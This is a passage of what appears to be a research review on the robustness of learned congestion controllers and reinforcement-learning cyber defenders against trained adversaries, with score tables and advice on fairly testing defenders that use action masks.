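In *CCLab*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested whether learned congestion controllers are more fragile than conventional ones. They trained an adversary against each controller in an emulated network. In one test, the adversary falsified the controller's reading of the minimum round-trip time by up to 50 per cent. In the other, it varied the link's bandwidth, with limits on how abruptly the bandwidth could change. The table shows how far each controller's use of the available bandwidth fell.

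| Controller | Type | False delay readings | Hostile bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | Learned | 3% | 7% |
| Orca | Learned | 8% | 12% |
| TCP Vegas | Conventional | 10% | 17% |
| BBR | Conventional | 15% | Not tested |
| TCP Illinois | Conventional | Not tested | 18% |
| Cubic | Conventional | Not tested | 19% |
| TCP LP | Conventional | Not tested | 30% |

The learned controllers did better in both tests. Chen and colleagues found that these controllers make larger adjustments to their sending and match them more closely to changes in bandwidth, rather than adjusting more smoothly as the researchers had suspected. TCP LP did poorly partly because its designers built it to give way to other traffic.

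These results seem to conflict with REGUARD's, where Sage did far worse than conventional controllers, but the studies use different measures. Chen and colleagues compare each controller with its own normal performance, whereas regret compares it with the best alternative, so a controller can stay close to its normal performance and still do far worse than another controller. Orca and Canopy may also be more robust than most learned controllers. Orca adds a learned agent to a conventional TCP system that continues to make fine adjustments, and Canopy's training includes formal checks of its behaviour.

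The effects of retraining also differed between the studies. Retraining Orca on hostile conditions raised its use of bandwidth under attack from 85.5 to 91.7 per cent and changed its ordinary performance by less than 1 per cent. Sage performed much worse under ordinary conditions after retraining, possibly because it was retrained on recordings of its own behaviour under difficult conditions, which contain few examples of success.

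### Trained attackers in CAGE Challenge 4

*TRIDENT* (2026) comes closest to testing masked defenders. Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each of four defenders in the CAGE Challenge 4 simulator, while the defenders' policies stayed fixed. The defenders' losses rose by 628 per cent on average.

| Defender | Score against the default attacker | Score against the trained attacker | Increase in loss |
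|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP, retrained | −202 | −2,084 | 930% |
| H-MARL Expert | −133 | −850 | 541% |
| A second H-MARL defender | −941 | −2,242 | 138% |
| Independent PPO agents | −171 | −1,717 | 903% |

The percentages depend heavily on the starting score. Under attack, the second H-MARL defender's score fell by about 1,300 points and H-MARL Expert's by about 700, but the second defender's percentage is much smaller because its starting score was already poor.

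Earlier tests had missed most of this weakness. In *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024), Singh, Rathbun and colleagues built H-MARL Expert and tested it against four attackers with fixed behaviour. The table combines their scores with later ones for the same defender.

| Attacker | Who ran the test | Score of H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Stealthy | Singh and colleagues | −100 |
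| Aggressive scanning | Singh and colleagues | −118 |
| Default | Singh and colleagues | −130 |
| Focused on the most critical service | Singh and colleagues | −173 |
| Trained by PPO | Masukawa and colleagues | −272 |
| Adjusted by hand to maximise disruption | Rice and colleagues | −843 |
| Trained by Trident's method | Masukawa and colleagues | −850 |

The hand-adjusted attacker did almost as much damage as Trident's, so exposing this weakness did not require a learned attacker. Against KEEP, however, Trident's attacker did far more damage, with a score of −2,084 compared with −1,116 for the hand-adjusted one.

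### Which of these defenders had masks

Singh and colleagues mask every action except Sleep while an agent's previous action is still in progress. They describe this as part of their general set-up, so it probably applies to all three defenders that Masukawa and colleagues took from the Singh group's published code. The scores confirm this for H-MARL Expert. Its starting score in the Trident tests was −133, close to the −136 that Rice and colleagues measured with the mask and far from the −282 they measured without it.

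KEEP has no mask of this kind. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes a policy that applies the softmax to the scores of all its actions. Its separate check for busy agents has much the same effect as the mask.

Both methods deal with invalid actions. The figure of 628 per cent shows that a defender can choose only valid actions and still lose badly to an attacker trained against it. None of the published descriptions mentions a safety mask on any of the four defenders, and Masukawa and colleagues did not compare defenders with and without one. The figure therefore doesn't show whether a safety mask would have reduced the damage or given the attacker something else to exploit. These attackers start with a foothold inside the network, so they have more access than a traffic-only adversary.

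A mask can change the score a lot without changing the defence. When Rice and colleagues switched off H-MARL Expert's mask, the simulator executed the same actions at every step of all 100 episodes. The defender still lost 146 more points per episode, all in penalties for dropped Restore orders, like those KEEP incurred without its check. A tester who looked only at the score would have concluded that the mask improved security.

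### A sound test for a masked defender

The attacker has to adapt to the mask. The table shows why, using invented losses for a defender with and without a mask.

| Attacker trained against | Loss without the mask | Loss with the mask |
|---|---|---|
| The defender without the mask | 60 | 20 |
| The defender with the mask | 30 | 75 |

The mask makes the defender worse against an attacker that can adapt to whichever version is in use, because the loss rises from 60 to 75. The attacker developed against the masked defender might have learned, for example, to keep the SDN controller's backlog above the threshold that blocks DROP_FLOW. Testing only with the attack developed against the unmasked defender would suggest that the mask helps, because it reduces the loss from that attack from 60 to 20.

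For a fair test of the six-action defender, this attacker should be a traffic-only adversary. When Jamshidi and colleagues tested proposed rule changes, a language model designed the scenarios, so no attacker learned from the new mask.

Testing a defender against one trained attacker is not enough, because that attacker may have learned poorly. The PPO attackers that Masukawa and colleagues trained for comparison raised losses by only 36 per cent on average, which would have made the same four defenders look fairly robust. In a second simulator, CyberWheel, the PPO attacker did more damage than Trident's. A tester should therefore try several kinds of attacker and report the worst result for each version of the defender.

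A regret search could look for failures caused by the mask. It would use the same defender without its mask as the reference policy and search for traffic where removing the mask helps most. Hè and colleagues did not try this, but it would only require changing the reference policy in their method.

Both versions also need to be tested with the same network, traffic, attacker access and random draws. In *MTD-Playground*, Farhad, Tahera and colleagues (2026) reviewed tests of defences that keep changing a network's paths or addresses. They found no two studies that used the same infrastructure, so it was impossible to tell whether a difference in results came from the defence or the test.

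Even on matched networks, KEEP's random choice of actions affects its score. Rice and colleagues found that the average scores of identical copies differed by up to 15 points on the same 100 episodes, and by up to 89 against the attacker built for disruption. That attacker also raised the standard error from about 6 points to 32, so a tester would need roughly 2,600 episodes to get the same precision.

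Evaluations should include both averages and tail measures, such as the mean of the worst tenth of episodes and the single worst result. Park's average gap under REGUARD's workloads was 43.5 per cent, but its largest gap was 204 per cent. With 100 episodes, the worst tenth contains only ten, so a reliable tail measure takes more episodes than a reliable average.

Finally, each comparison should change only the mask. Three comparisons answer different questions:

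| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| A policy trained without the mask, tested with and without it | The effect of adding a mask to an existing defender |
| Policies trained with and without the mask, both tested with it | The effect of the mask on learning |
| A policy trained with the mask, tested with and without it | The damage if the mask fails |

Whether a mask helps during training can depend on the amount of training. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP with and without its check for busy agents, using four pairs of runs that started from identical networks, and tested both versions with the check on. After 100 updates, the version trained without the check scored higher in every pair, by 454 to 1,654 points. From 200 updates on, it scored lower in every pair, by 63 to 460 points. They continued three of the runs with the check to 2,000 updates, and the final scores ranged from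 −317 to −190. With only one training run per version, researchers could easily mistake a difference of that size, 127 points, for the effect of a mask.
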